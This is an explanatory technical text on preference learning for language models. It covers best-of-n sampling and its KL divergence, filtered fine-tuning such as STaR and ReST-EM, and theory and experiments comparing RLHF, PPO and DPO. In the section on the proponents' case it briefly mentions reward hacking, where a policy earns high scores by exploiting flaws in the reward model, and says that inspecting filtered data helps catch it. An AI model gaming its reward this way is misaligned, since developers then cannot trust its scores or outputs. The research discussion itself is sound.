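Cumulative probabilities give the output distribution of best-of-n. Best-of-4 returns A only when all four samples are A, with probability 0.5⁴, or 0.06. It returns A or B when none of the four is C, with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.66. It therefore returns B with probability 0.59 and C with the remaining 0.34. The mean reward is 1.28 and the KL divergence is 0.53 nats. Under the RLHF formula, the same reward requires 0.47 nats, so best-of-4 is close to the ideal trade-off between reward and divergence here, and much closer than the pass filter was.

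For real language models, researchers usually estimate the KL divergence of best-of-n with a formula that needs only n. To derive it, let u be an answer's rank, meaning the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. If no single answer has a noticeable probability, the ranks of the reference model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n samples has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density n uⁿ⁻¹. The reference density is 1, so n uⁿ⁻¹ is also the ratio between the two. The KL divergence is the average of its logarithm over best-of-n answers:

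log n + (n − 1) × average of log u

Under best-of-n, log u averages −1/n, so the result is

log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4 the formula gives 0.64 nats, more than the true 0.53. The two differ because A, B and C each cover a wide band of ranks. Best-of-4 favours high ranks within each band, but every rank in a band corresponds to the same answer, so this part of the shift doesn't change the distribution over answers. Merging outcomes cannot increase a KL divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, although much of the earlier literature had used it as an equality.

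The error can be large. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. The true KL divergence stays below log 2 (0.69 nats) for any n, because best-of-n can at most double the good answer's probability, but the formula gives 3.6 nats at n = 100 and keeps growing with n. For n above 1, the formula is exact only in the idealised case where every answer has negligible probability. If no answer is more probable than δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so the formula works well when n samples are unlikely to include the same answer twice. Long free-form answers will often meet that condition, but multiple-choice answers won't.

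Even where the formula holds, large shifts take a lot of compute, since each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) drew up to 12,500 samples per prompt, or about 8.4 nats by the formula. Generating and scoring the answers to 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 GPU hours. Most of the benefit comes with far fewer samples. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n beats a single answer from the reference model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16.

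Best-of-n by itself does not change the model's weights, so a developer who uses it to serve answers must generate n samples for every request. Fine-tuning on the winning answers moves that extra computation into training.

### The link to policy gradients

Actual fine-tuning takes a limited number of gradient steps and rarely reaches an exact fit. It helps to know in which direction one step goes. Let p now be the pass rate of the current policy, the sum of π_θ(y | x) over all passing answers. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

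∇ log p = (1/p) × Σ π_θ(y | x) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) = average of ∇ log π_θ(y | x) over passing answers

where the sum runs over passing answers. The right-hand side is the imitation update on passing answers that the current policy has just written. As Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out, on-policy filtering is therefore gradient ascent on the log of the pass rate.

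REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, follows the gradient of the pass rate p when the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Filtering follows ∇ log p, which is 1/p times ∇p, so for a single prompt the two gradients point the same way and differ only in length. This difference matters when training covers many prompts. Compared with REINFORCE, filtering multiplies the update by 100 for a prompt with a 1% pass rate and by 2 for one with a 50% pass rate, while GRPO's multipliers are about 10 and 2. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these weightings to the plain pass rate. With a flexible enough policy, all of them have the same optimum, in which every answer passes.

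The logarithm appears only if each prompt counts equally, however many of its answers pass. If the developer pools all the passing answers and weights them equally, easy prompts contribute more answers, and the first step follows the gradient of the plain pass rate. This is how Zelikman and colleagues interpret STaR. Capping the number of answers per prompt gives a weighting between the two.

The link to policy gradients strictly holds only for the first step after sampling, because later steps reuse answers from a policy that has since changed. Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as an approximation to a policy gradient partly for this reason, and partly because it takes the model's most probable answer instead of a random sample. Taking the most probable answer reduces noise but may bias which lines of reasoning STaR finds.

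### What repeated rounds do

Singh and colleagues justify repeated rounds with expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for fitting a model when some of the data are missing. Here the missing information is which answer leads to a pass. For any distribution q over passing answers,

log p ≥ −KL(q ‖ π_θ)

The expectation step sets q to the current policy conditioned on passing, which maximises the right-hand side. This q has a KL divergence of log(1/p) from the policy, as before, so the two sides are then equal. In practice, this step consists of sampling and filtering. The maximisation step holds q fixed and fits the policy to it by imitation, which raises the right-hand side or leaves it unchanged. The pass rate therefore cannot fall from one round to the next.

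This guarantee covers the average log pass rate on the training prompts and assumes that both steps are exact. If they were, more rounds would not help. In the example, the policy gives only B and C after one exact fit, and both pass, so filtering again changes nothing. Repetition helps in practice because the fit is partial and because a model that has learned from some problems may now solve others for which it had no passing sample. When Singh and colleagues tested a single round with three times as many samples, the largest PaLM 2 model reached 40.3% on MATH, compared with 41% after two rounds of the usual procedure and 41.9% after three.

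Repeated rounds of filtered fine-tuning soon stop improving test accuracy much. Singh and colleagues found that most of the improvement on test problems came in the first round, although accuracy on the training problems kept rising with each round. On APPS, which has about a third as many training problems as MATH, test accuracy fell in the second round, probably because of overfitting. Havrilla and colleagues saw accuracy level off after two rounds when the first samples came from a supervised fine-tuned model and after four when they came from a pretrained one.

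Repeating best-of-n has a different effect, because there is always a best answer to select. Each round raises the cumulative probabilities to the power n, so two exact rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to one round of best-of-16, and three are equivalent to best-of-64. In the example, two rounds give C a probability of 0.81 and a third makes it almost certain. The KL divergence is 0.53 nats after one round and 1.57 after two, and approaches its maximum of 2.30 as rounds continue. ReST's rising threshold has a similar effect, since raising it from 1 to 2 leaves only C. If the reward model has overrated C, further rounds will amplify the mistake. As a safeguard, Dong and colleagues offer the option of ranking answers by their reward minus β times the log ratio between the current policy and the initial one, which penalises drift without changing the imitation loss.

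### The proponents' case

Supporters of filtered fine-tuning value its stability most. Every update raises the probability of accepted text, using the same loss as supervised fine-tuning. Dong and colleagues argue that this makes RAFT steadier than PPO and easier to tune. Sampling, scoring and training are also separate stages, so developers need to load only one model at a time.

Ranking answers also makes the method insensitive to the scale of the reward. If a reward model's scores all become ten times larger, the best answer to each prompt stays the same. In RLHF, the same change effectively divides β by ten. Dong and colleagues hypothesised that ranking would also help with noisy rewards, and gave some supporting evidence.

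In practice, too, filtered fine-tuning can use very different filters. Uesato and colleagues ran the same loop with three filters on a 70-billion-parameter model. One checked the final answer, another used a reward model that predicted whether the final answer would be right, and the third used a reward model that judged each step. They started from a supervised fine-tuned model and, for each filter, used the same method of choosing a final answer at test time before and after training. The share of wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2% with the final-answer check, from 14.8% to 12.7% with the outcome reward model, and from 14.1% to 12.9% with the step reward model. These gains are modest, but changing the filter required little modification to the loop.

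A filter can also select for something other than correctness. In *Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2024) scored correct answers at +1 and confident wrong answers at −1. They scored "I don't know" in between, and higher after a longer attempt. They resampled answers according to these scores, removed the confident mistakes and fine-tuned on the rest. They report 10–24% higher precision than competing methods, with the model declining to answer 18–36% of questions.

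Filtered data are also easy to inspect. Every training target is a complete accepted answer, and the whole dataset exists before training begins, so a developer can read a sample, search for a bad habit and delete the examples that show it. Dong and colleagues suggest that monitoring the selected answers helps catch reward hacking, where a policy earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model. However, inspection takes effort, and some faults are hard to see. For example, an answer check will accept a correct result reached by wrong reasoning.

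The experimental support is strongest for mathematics and code, where outputs are easy to check. ReST-EM raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points on both MATH and APPS, with slightly larger gains for larger models. RFT, by contrast, failed at 33 billion parameters, although Singh and colleagues tested ReST-EM on harder problems and different models. They also found that fine-tuning on model-written solutions to about 5,000 MATH problems, with one solution to each, gave better results than fine-tuning on human-written ones, possibly because the model-written solutions were closer to what the model would already write. Havrilla and colleagues found that expert iteration matched or beat PPO in most of their tests on word problems, with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

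These results mostly measure accuracy, and imitating only correct answers may make a model worse in other ways. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as its main iterative baseline, says that this approach often harms calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right.

### Prompts with no passing answer

The model learns nothing from a prompt if none of its samples pass. For a prompt with a 1% pass rate, 32 samples all fail about 72% of the time, and at 0.1% about 97% of the time. This weakens the extra emphasis that the logarithm places on hard prompts. In the version that Davis and Recht analyse, training skips any prompt without a correct sample. With 32 samples, the average multiplier at a 1% pass rate is about 27 instead of 100, and it cannot exceed 32 at any pass rate.

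Zelikman and colleagues found that STaR eventually stopped solving new training problems for this reason. Their remedy was rationalisation, in which they give the model the correct answer as a hint and ask it for reasoning that leads there. They then remove the hint from the prompt and train on the reasoning as if the model had found it unaided. This adds hard problems to the training data, but also makes it easier for the model to reach the right answer by bad reasoning. In early experiments with ReST-EM, Singh and colleagues found that rationalisation produced many more such false positives, and they left it out.

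Another solution is to train on answers from a stronger model. Singh and colleagues trained a smaller PaLM 2 model on solutions from a larger one and got better results than with the smaller model's own solutions, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems. The developers of the strongest model don't have this option. Switching to reinforcement learning doesn't remove the obstacle either if the reward is still pass or fail. Davis and Recht note that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, no policy-gradient method can make progress.

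## The case for a separate reward model and reinforcement learning

DPO and filtered fine-tuning both avoid the reinforcement-learning loop of RLHF, so anyone defending RLHF has to explain what the loop adds. It can't add information about people's preferences, because the reward model is trained on the same comparisons that DPO uses, and fitting a network to a dataset can lose information but not create it. The answers that the policy generates during training add no such information either, because only the reward model scores them.

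*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and reinforcement learning with a separate reward model reach the same policy if the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as DPO's implicit reward and both methods optimise perfectly. Under these conditions, both methods fit the same function to the preference data. The result holds however few preference comparisons there are and however badly they cover the possible answers. Yet in the earlier comparisons of training methods that the paper cites, methods that train a reward model and sample new answers consistently did better.

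### Why judging may be easier to learn than writing

Their explanation starts from the fact that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Anyone can confirm that 101 × 103 = 10,403, but finding those factors takes longer. The argument then runs as follows:

1. For many tasks, the reward function is simpler than the policy that does best under it.
2. A network needs fewer comparisons to learn a simple function than a complicated one, even if it is large enough to represent both.
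3. Reward learning therefore tends to settle on a fairly simple reward function. Reinforcement learning then finds a good policy for that function, which takes computation but no more labels.
4. DPO skips the reward function and chooses among all the policies that the network can represent, so it needs more comparisons to rule out the bad ones.

On this account, using a reward model adds the assumption that a fairly simple rule lies behind the labels. If the assumption is right, RLHF can ignore every policy that only a complicated rule would favour. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under further idealised conditions, RLHF finds the policy that direct training would choose if it were restricted to policies that are optimal for simple reward functions. They know of no practical way to impose that restriction except to learn the reward first.

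Premise 2 is the least secure. Standard learning theory doesn't support it, because a reward model and a policy of the same size have the same number of possible functions to learn from. Swamy and colleagues rely instead on evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions first. Researchers have proposed several competing explanations for this tendency.

DPO also learns a reward function, since the policy defines an implicit reward. But the policy has to express that reward one token at a time, which can make a simple function complicated. Suppose an answer has two words and earns a reward of 1 if the second word is correct and 0 otherwise. The reference model opens with "So" or "Well" equally often. Its second word is correct 90% of the time after "So" and 10% of the time after "Well".

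The reward function ignores the opening word, but the optimal policy can't. The policy weights each opening word by its reference probability times the average of e^(r/β) over the endings that the reference model would write. With β = 1, this gives

"So": 0.5 × (0.9e + 0.1) = 1.27  
"Well": 0.5 × (0.1e + 0.9) = 0.59

The optimal policy therefore opens with "So" 68% of the time. To learn this from comparisons, DPO must learn which openings tend to lead the reference model to good endings, and in a real answer it must do this across hundreds of tokens. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that a reward model needs to learn only the reward, while the policy's target mixes the reward with the reference model's behaviour at every token.

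### The summarisation experiments

Swamy and colleagues tested the argument on the Reddit summarisation task, using Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the reward model and the DPO policy from the same supervised fine-tuned model and on the same comparisons. To avoid comparing two different optimisers, they used online DPO instead of PPO. The policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst as a pair. The policy generated all its summaries before the update, so this was a mild form of on-policy training.

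Online DPO's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than ordinary DPO's. A round of online DPO also improved a policy that had already finished DPO training, and improved it more than a second pass over the original comparisons did. That round used no new human labels, so the reward model must have learned something from the comparisons that DPO had missed.

Several other explanations fit the results poorly. If extra samples simply made optimisation easier, more of them should have helped, but nearly tripling the training set with additional prompts barely changed the win rate. Better control of drift can't account for the whole gap, because both methods used the same penalty. The reward model also didn't need more varied data than the policy. When Swamy and colleagues replaced the comparisons with pairs from a single model, labelled by GPT-4o, online DPO still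 improved the finished DPO policy.

In the experiments, a separate reward model did generalise better than DPO's implicit reward. It predicted held-out labels more accurately and was better at picking the best of many new summaries. Both started from the same model and used the same data, so the difference needs another explanation, and the simplicity argument is one possibility. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as larger ones, as one would expect if judging summaries is fairly simple.

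If the argument is right, the advantage should also disappear when judging is as hard as writing. When Swamy and colleagues asked for two-word summaries, which are easier to write, online DPO improved the win rate by about one point at most. In a second test, they replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. Computing this score requires the human summary, and a model that had that summary could copy it. Online DPO gave no improvement in this test, although a second pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, which shows there was still room to improve.

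These are the most persuasive results, because the argument predicted them in advance, but the two-word test may have a more ordinary explanation. Twenty-five two-word summaries of the same post probably differ little, so there may be little to learn from comparing the best with the worst. The argument also implies that the gap should close with unlimited comparisons, yet it stayed roughly constant as Swamy and colleagues added data. They reply that even the full dataset is far too small for the gap to close, which may be true, but it means the prediction hasn't been tested.

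### Using and testing the reward model on its own

A reward model can also score answers to prompts that nobody has labelled. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tried this with Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2 that solved 46% of the GSM8K word problems. They ran PPO on the GSM8K training prompts, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model scoring the answers, and accuracy rose to 62%. DPO can't use such prompts until someone supplies and ranks answers to them.

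However, the benefit was narrow. A 13-billion-parameter reward model gave worse results on mathematics prompts than on the kind it was trained on. When Ivison and colleagues added mathematics and coding prompts to try to improve a general assistant, its average score over 11 benchmarks fell slightly. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the same mixture cut the average from 65.8 to 58.9.

Developers can also test a reward model before using it to train a policy. Ivison and colleagues tested four reward models using RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model ranks known good answers above bad ones, and best-of-16 sampling on the benchmarks that require long answers. Two of the models were trained on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4, and the other two on a mixture about four times as large.

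| Reward model | RewardBench score | Best-of-16 average | Average over all 11 benchmarks after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy. The reward model that did best in the best-of-16 test did lead to the best policy, but a gain of more than four points in that test shrank to 0.6 after PPO. Being able to test a reward model separately is convenient, but these tests predicted the finished policy's performance poorly.

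Developers can also repair a separate reward model before they change the policy. If it has a fault, they can collect comparisons that expose the fault, retrain the reward model and check the result. They can test DPO's implicit reward on held-out comparisons too, but they can't correct it without changing the policy. Ivison and colleagues suggest gathering new labels as the policy changes, to keep the reward model accurate, but they did not try it.

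### PPO against DPO in dialogue and code

By 2024, DPO led many academic benchmarks, while the best-known commercial assistants used PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) set out to explain this discrepancy, starting with a theoretical weakness in DPO. In one example, the reference model gives two answers equally often and never gives a third, and the only comparison favours the first answer over the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the second answer has zero probability, even if the policy gives the third answer 90% of the time. RLHF's KL penalty rules out that policy, because the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is infinite.

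This example depends heavily on the reference model giving the third answer zero probability. If the model gave that answer occasionally, a reward model that overrated it could make RLHF favour it too. Xu and colleagues accept that reward models make such mistakes, but argue that the KL penalty on sampled answers limits their effect.

Their experiments compared PPO with ordinary DPO and with iterative DPO, which repeatedly samples new answers, labels them and trains on the resulting pairs. The dialogue and safety tasks used Llama 2 7B, and the coding results below are for Code Llama 34B.

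| Task and measure | Supervised model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: score from an independent reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety: share of safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| APPS, introductory problems: solved within 5 attempts | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems: solved within 5 attempts | 3.9% | not tested | 3.7% | 9.1% |
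| CodeContests: solved with 10 submissions chosen from 1,000 samples | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

PPO's lead in dialogue is modest. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer to DPO's for 42 of 100 queries and DPO's for 30, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. Human judges preferred PPO's answers by 45% to 29%. On the safety task the two methods were about equally safe, but PPO's answers were more helpful. Relative to a public baseline model, PPO scored +1.69 for helpfulness and DPO −2.86.

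The gaps are far larger in code, but those experiments involved no learned reward model. Xu and colleagues ran each program on test cases and gave PPO a reward of 10 if it passed them all and 0 otherwise. The results therefore support reinforcement learning with a verifier, not the two-stage method as a whole. DPO's score of zero on CodeContests is hard to interpret because something went badly wrong in that run. The model trained on correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset and ended up writing meaningless fragments. Iterative DPO is the fairer comparison, and it too scored below the supervised model. PPO's advantage also depended on model size. With Code Llama 7B, PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory APPS problems, while the supervised model solved 30.0%.

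### How much tuning PPO needs

PPO got these results only after careful tuning. When Xu and colleagues first ran it on APPS, with 64 answers per batch, the share of introductory problems solved fell from the supervised model's 38.6% to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages within each batch brought it back to 38.1%. Larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy raised it to 44.4%.

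This may help explain why Rafailov and colleagues found in 2023 that DPO beat PPO even when PPO trained on the true reward. However, PPO was less sensitive to these changes in dialogue, where they raised its score only from 0.706 to 0.718 and even the untuned version beat DPO.

DPO has fewer settings to tune than PPO, but it was more sensitive to the match between the data and the model. On the safety data, DPO's share of safe answers ranged from 55.4% to 95.8%, depending on the starting model and on which pairs Xu and colleagues removed. PPO's share stayed above 92% throughout.

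### Algorithm, data and cost

Ivison and colleagues give a better estimate of what PPO adds for a general assistant, because they changed one component at a time. They trained Tülu 2 13B with DPO and with PPO on five preference datasets, and trained PPO's reward model on the same comparisons they used for DPO. PPO had the higher average score on all five datasets, with a statistically significant mean lead of 0.7 points, but its lead was only 0.1 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

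Some categories differed by more than the average, in both directions. PPO was ahead by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but behind by 2.5 in truthfulness. Instruction following, the category closest to ordinary chat, improved by 0.1, though PPO gained 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, one of the tests in that category. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were much more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may account for part of the improvement there.

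The choice of data mattered much more than the algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 datasets of various sizes, average scores ranged from 51.5 for one collection of chatbot comparisons to 61.0 for UltraFeedback. Switching from DPO to PPO on UltraFeedback added 1.2 points, and replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with the 70-billion-parameter one added another 0.6. A team still using mediocre comparisons would probably gain more by replacing them than by adopting PPO. The methods ranked in the same order with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, where DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO 64.9, or 65.8 with the larger reward model.

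PPO needs more memory and computation than DPO to gain its extra points. For the best Tülu 2 model, PPO's networks have more than 96 billion parameters, 70 billion of them in the reward model, compared with 26 billion for DPO. PPO also has to generate new answers during training. Xu and colleagues generated 512 for each batch and made five passes over the dialogue data. Five passes over a set of 170,000 prompts would require about 850,000 new answers, each up to 256 tokens long. Their DPO runs made two passes over stored answers and generated none.

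Searching for good settings multiplies this cost. Ivison and colleagues found that the strength of the KL penalty needed tuning, although the larger reward model was less sensitive to it. They acknowledge that PPO needs much more computation than DPO, but they did not measure the difference. Their results therefore can't show whether spending the same money on better comparisons for DPO would have helped more. They say developers short of computation can use the 13-billion-parameter reward model and lose little.

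### When the reward model should help

In 2026, Shi and colleagues showed that the better method can depend on what the reward model and the policy network can represent. They prove that, with unlimited data, RLHF finds the best policy available when the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network can't represent the optimal policy, while DPO may find a worse one. When the policy network is flexible enough but the reward model isn't, DPO has the advantage, because RLHF optimises the wrong reward. If both fall short, either method can do better.

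They checked these predictions with GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model, and used an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, but lost when the reward model was weak, whether or not the policy was too. These tests are tiny by 2026 standards and confirm the theory under conditions designed to fit it. In a further experiment, reward learning also held up better than DPO as the number of comparisons shrank, and Shi and colleagues prove a related result about sample efficiency.

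They also use the theory to interpret the older studies, attributing PPO's wins in Xu and colleagues' and Ivison and colleagues' experiments to good reward signals, and DPO's win in 2023 to a weak reward model. A weak reward model can't fully explain DPO's win, because DPO also beat PPO when PPO used the true reward.

The case for a reward model is also stronger than the case for PPO in particular. Swamy and colleagues obtained their gains by using a reward model to label new answers, then training on them with DPO's loss. In Spangher and colleagues' tests, online DPO was among the best methods, alongside GRPO. Xu and colleagues had more mixed results with iterative DPO, which closed more than half of the gap between DPO and PPO in dialogue but did worse on the coding tasks than no further training.

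## How much each method learns from a fixed set of preference labels

Training on preferences uses three resources: labels, sampled answers and compute. A label is one judgement, such as a person's choice between two summaries. A sampled answer is new text from the model, which takes time to generate but needs no judge. Sampling and training both use compute. A method can use less of one resource but more of another. In Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments, online DPO learned more than ordinary DPO from the same comparisons, but it generated 25 summaries of every post. Li found offline methods that matched a GRPO variant on a small model with a fraction of the compute.

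Human preference labels are often harder to increase than samples or compute. This comparison therefore fixes the number of labels at n and lets each method use as many samples and as much compute as it needs. A method is better if its policy is closer to the one that the judges' preferences imply.

### What unlimited labels can and cannot fix

Some differences between the methods would remain even with unlimited labels. Swamy and colleagues proved that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy when the reward model can represent the same rewards as DPO's implicit reward. Shi and colleagues dropped that condition and analysed what happens when the reward model or the policy is too limited, still assuming unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. They score each policy by its value, which is the RLHF objective calculated with the true reward.

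Most of the examples have one prompt and three possible answers, called left, right and middle. Left and right each have a reward of 1, and middle has a reward of 0. The reference model gives each answer a third of the time, for a value of 0.67. With β = 0.1, the best policy splits its answers evenly between left and right and almost never gives middle, which raises the value to 0.96.

Now suppose a network cannot treat the middle answer independently, because its internal description of middle is the exact average of its descriptions of left and right. Any score it gives middle must then be the average of the other two scores. For a reward model, the score is the reward. For a policy, it is the log ratio between the answer's new probability and its old one. The results depend on which network has this restriction:

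| Restricted network | Value reached by RLHF | Value reached by DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Policy only | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Reward model only | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Both, in the same way | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When neither network is restricted, both methods fit the comparisons exactly and end at the same optimum, though they may get there in different ways. In GPT-2-large experiments, Shi and colleagues multiplied the reward by 0.4, 1 and 4. RLHF's advantage over online DPO grew with the multiplier, as their theory predicted.

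If only the policy is restricted, RLHF learns the correct rewards and then searches for the best available policy. The policy cannot make middle less likely than both of the others, so the best option is to give one good answer nearly every time. This yields a reward close to 1, minus a penalty of 0.1 × log 3, or 0.11. DPO misses this solution because its loss trains the policy's log ratios to predict the comparisons. Judges are evenly split between left and right, so any lead for left makes those predictions worse. The same lead improves the predictions for left against middle, but worsens those for right against middle by at least as much. The loss is therefore lowest when the policy stays the same as the reference model. In general, RLHF optimises a limited policy for reward, while DPO uses some of the policy's capacity to predict comparisons that may not matter for reward. In a closely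 related example, Shi and colleagues prove that sampling new pairs during training doesn't help DPO either.

The result reverses when the reward model is restricted, and DPO does better. The comparisons show that left and right are equal, and the restriction then forces the reward model to give middle the same score. Reinforcement learning therefore has no difference in reward to optimise and returns the reference model. DPO trains an unrestricted policy on the same comparisons and reaches the optimum.

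If both networks are too weak, neither method is better in general. They tie whenever the two networks can express the same rewards, as in the last row of the table. Otherwise the result can depend on luck. Suppose the reward model can only score left slightly above right, with middle in between. These scores are wrong, but they lead the policy to give left 67% of the time, middle 24% and right 9%. Because middle is now less common, RLHF's value rises to 0.73, while DPO with the restricted policy stays at 0.67. DPO wins if the reward model has the averaging restriction and the policy can represent everything except the exact optimum. DPO can then get arbitrarily close to 0.96, while RLHF stays at 0.67.

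It is hard to say which of these cases describes a real training run. Developers sometimes use a reward model much smaller than the policy, which makes the reward model more likely to fall short. But Shi and colleagues argue that when the two are the same size, the policy is more likely to fall short, because it has a more complicated function to learn.

### Whether a weak reward model explains DPO's win in 2023

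In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues started their reward model from GPT-2-large and trained it for only three epochs, so Shi and colleagues have some reason to call it weak. But its weakness can't explain why DPO outperformed PPO trained on the true reward.

In theory, RLHF with the true reward and perfect optimisation finds the best policy that the network can represent, so DPO can match it but never beat it. PPO's shortfall with the true reward therefore came from imperfect optimisation. A weak reward model could explain any further shortfall when PPO trained on learned rewards.

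Shi and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by replacing PPO with a regression loss, because it is more stable. They sampled two answers from the current policy and trained the gap between the answers' implicit rewards to match the gap between their scores. The comparisons are therefore better evidence about the value of a reward model than about the value of PPO. Poor optimisation can still produce a weak policy from an excellent reward model.

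### The cost of learning from few labels

A limited set of labels adds random error, and the size of that error depends on how much each method has to learn. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, analysed this for linear reward models and policies whose log-probabilities are linear up to a normalising constant. They measured how far each method falls short of the highest possible true reward. Both methods lose something to the penalty for drift. Apart from that loss, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the errors are of order

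RLHF: √(d_R / n)  
DPO: d_P / (βn)

where d_R and d_P are the numbers of parameters in the reward model and the policy. Lowering β reduces the loss from the penalty but increases DPO's other error. Balancing the two, with β of order √(d_P / n), makes DPO's error √(d_P / n). The comparison then depends on which network has more to learn. If the policy has ten times as many parameters as the reward model, DPO's error is about three times as large.

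Nika and colleagues also found that if no linear reward function fits the true reward, part of RLHF's error remains no matter how many comparisons it is trained on. Adjusting β can shrink the corresponding part of DPO's error. This is consistent with the example in which only the reward model was restricted.

These formulas don't directly explain a gap between the methods in language models, because the two networks often have almost the same number of parameters. Shi and colleagues therefore asked whether DPO could need more labels even when the parameter counts are equal.

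Their answer builds on the fact that a policy has to express the reward one token at a time. Under the RLHF objective, the quantity that it must learn for each token is

token's own reward + β log [average of e^(later reward / β) over the reference model's continuations]

The term after the plus sign is a value function, which a separate reward model doesn't need to learn. In the earlier example with the opening words "So" and "Well", it is 0.93 for "So" and 0.16 for "Well" when β = 1. DPO has to learn this gap of 0.78 from the comparisons, even though the opening word earns no reward.

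This extra term matters most when the reward is sparse, meaning that it depends on only k of the network's d features. Most of the reward model's weights are then zero, and a method that exploits this has far fewer weights to estimate. But the value function can depend on any feature that helps predict how the reference model will continue. Adding it to a sparse reward can make every feature's weight non-zero, so the policy can have d weights to learn instead of k.

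Shi and colleagues built a task in which exactly this happens. They measured the squared error in each method's estimates of the reward gap between the two answers in a pair, averaged over the training pairs. The errors are of order

DPO: d / n  
Best sparse reward estimator: k log d / n

If d = 1,000, k = 50 and n = 10,000, DPO's error is of order 0.1 and the sparse estimator's is of order 0.035, about a third as much. These figures leave out unknown constants, so they indicate only rough magnitudes. The assumed sparsity of 5% is plausible. Shi and colleagues cite a finding by Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) that an effective reward model built on frozen features used only 4.2% to 7.5% of them.

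### How much the sparse example proves

The advantage shown by the two formulas is hard to obtain in practice. The best sparse estimator has to find the right 50 features among 1,000, and there are far too many possible sets to check them all. A practical alternative adds a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. Its guaranteed error is of order √(k log d / n), or 0.19 in the example, which is worse than DPO's 0.1.

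Another problem is that the proof that DPO cannot do better than d / n requires at least about d² comparisons. In the example, that is a million, a hundred times as many as we assumed. With a million comparisons, DPO's error is of order 0.001 and the practical estimator's guarantee is 0.019. The practical estimator's guarantee is weaker than d / n wherever the lower bound for DPO applies. The practical estimator may do better than its guarantee, but only the impractical one has a proven advantage over DPO.

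Developers normally train a reward model by minimising the classification loss over all the weights, without using either sparse method. In this construction, that gives the reward model the same guarantee of order d / n as DPO. Any advantage in practice must therefore come from neural networks finding simple reward functions even when training does not explicitly favour them. Swamy and colleagues' argument relies on the same tendency.

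The task is also artificial. Every answer has two tokens, and in the training data the second token repeats the first. Shi and colleagues chose the features so that the value function would not preserve the sparsity, and they gave both methods the correct weights for the second token. They acknowledge that the theorems don't directly extend to answers longer than two tokens, though they expect the intuition to hold. The result proves that a gap can exist but gives no estimate of its size in a real language model.

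To look for such a gap in practice, they trained GPT-2-large on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of comparisons about safety and helpfulness. They first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions and answers, then trained it either with DPO or as a reward model on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. One set of labels recorded which answer was better and another which was safer. With both sets, the separate reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the number of comparisons fell.

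This supports the prediction, but the model was small and Shi and colleagues did not tune the settings extensively. They also compared only the two reward functions and did not train a policy on the explicit one. The experiment therefore did not test whether better reward estimates lead to a better policy, as they should if the optimisation works well.

### Why implicit rewards generalise differently

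A small dataset contains only a few of the ways to word a good answer, so a method learns more from each label if it can apply the judgement to other wordings. To study this, Razin, Lin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, with the same comparisons and loss (*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, 2025). An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's hidden representation of the whole answer, a list of numbers that tends to reflect meaning. An implicit reward model computes its score from the probabilities of the particular tokens in the answer.

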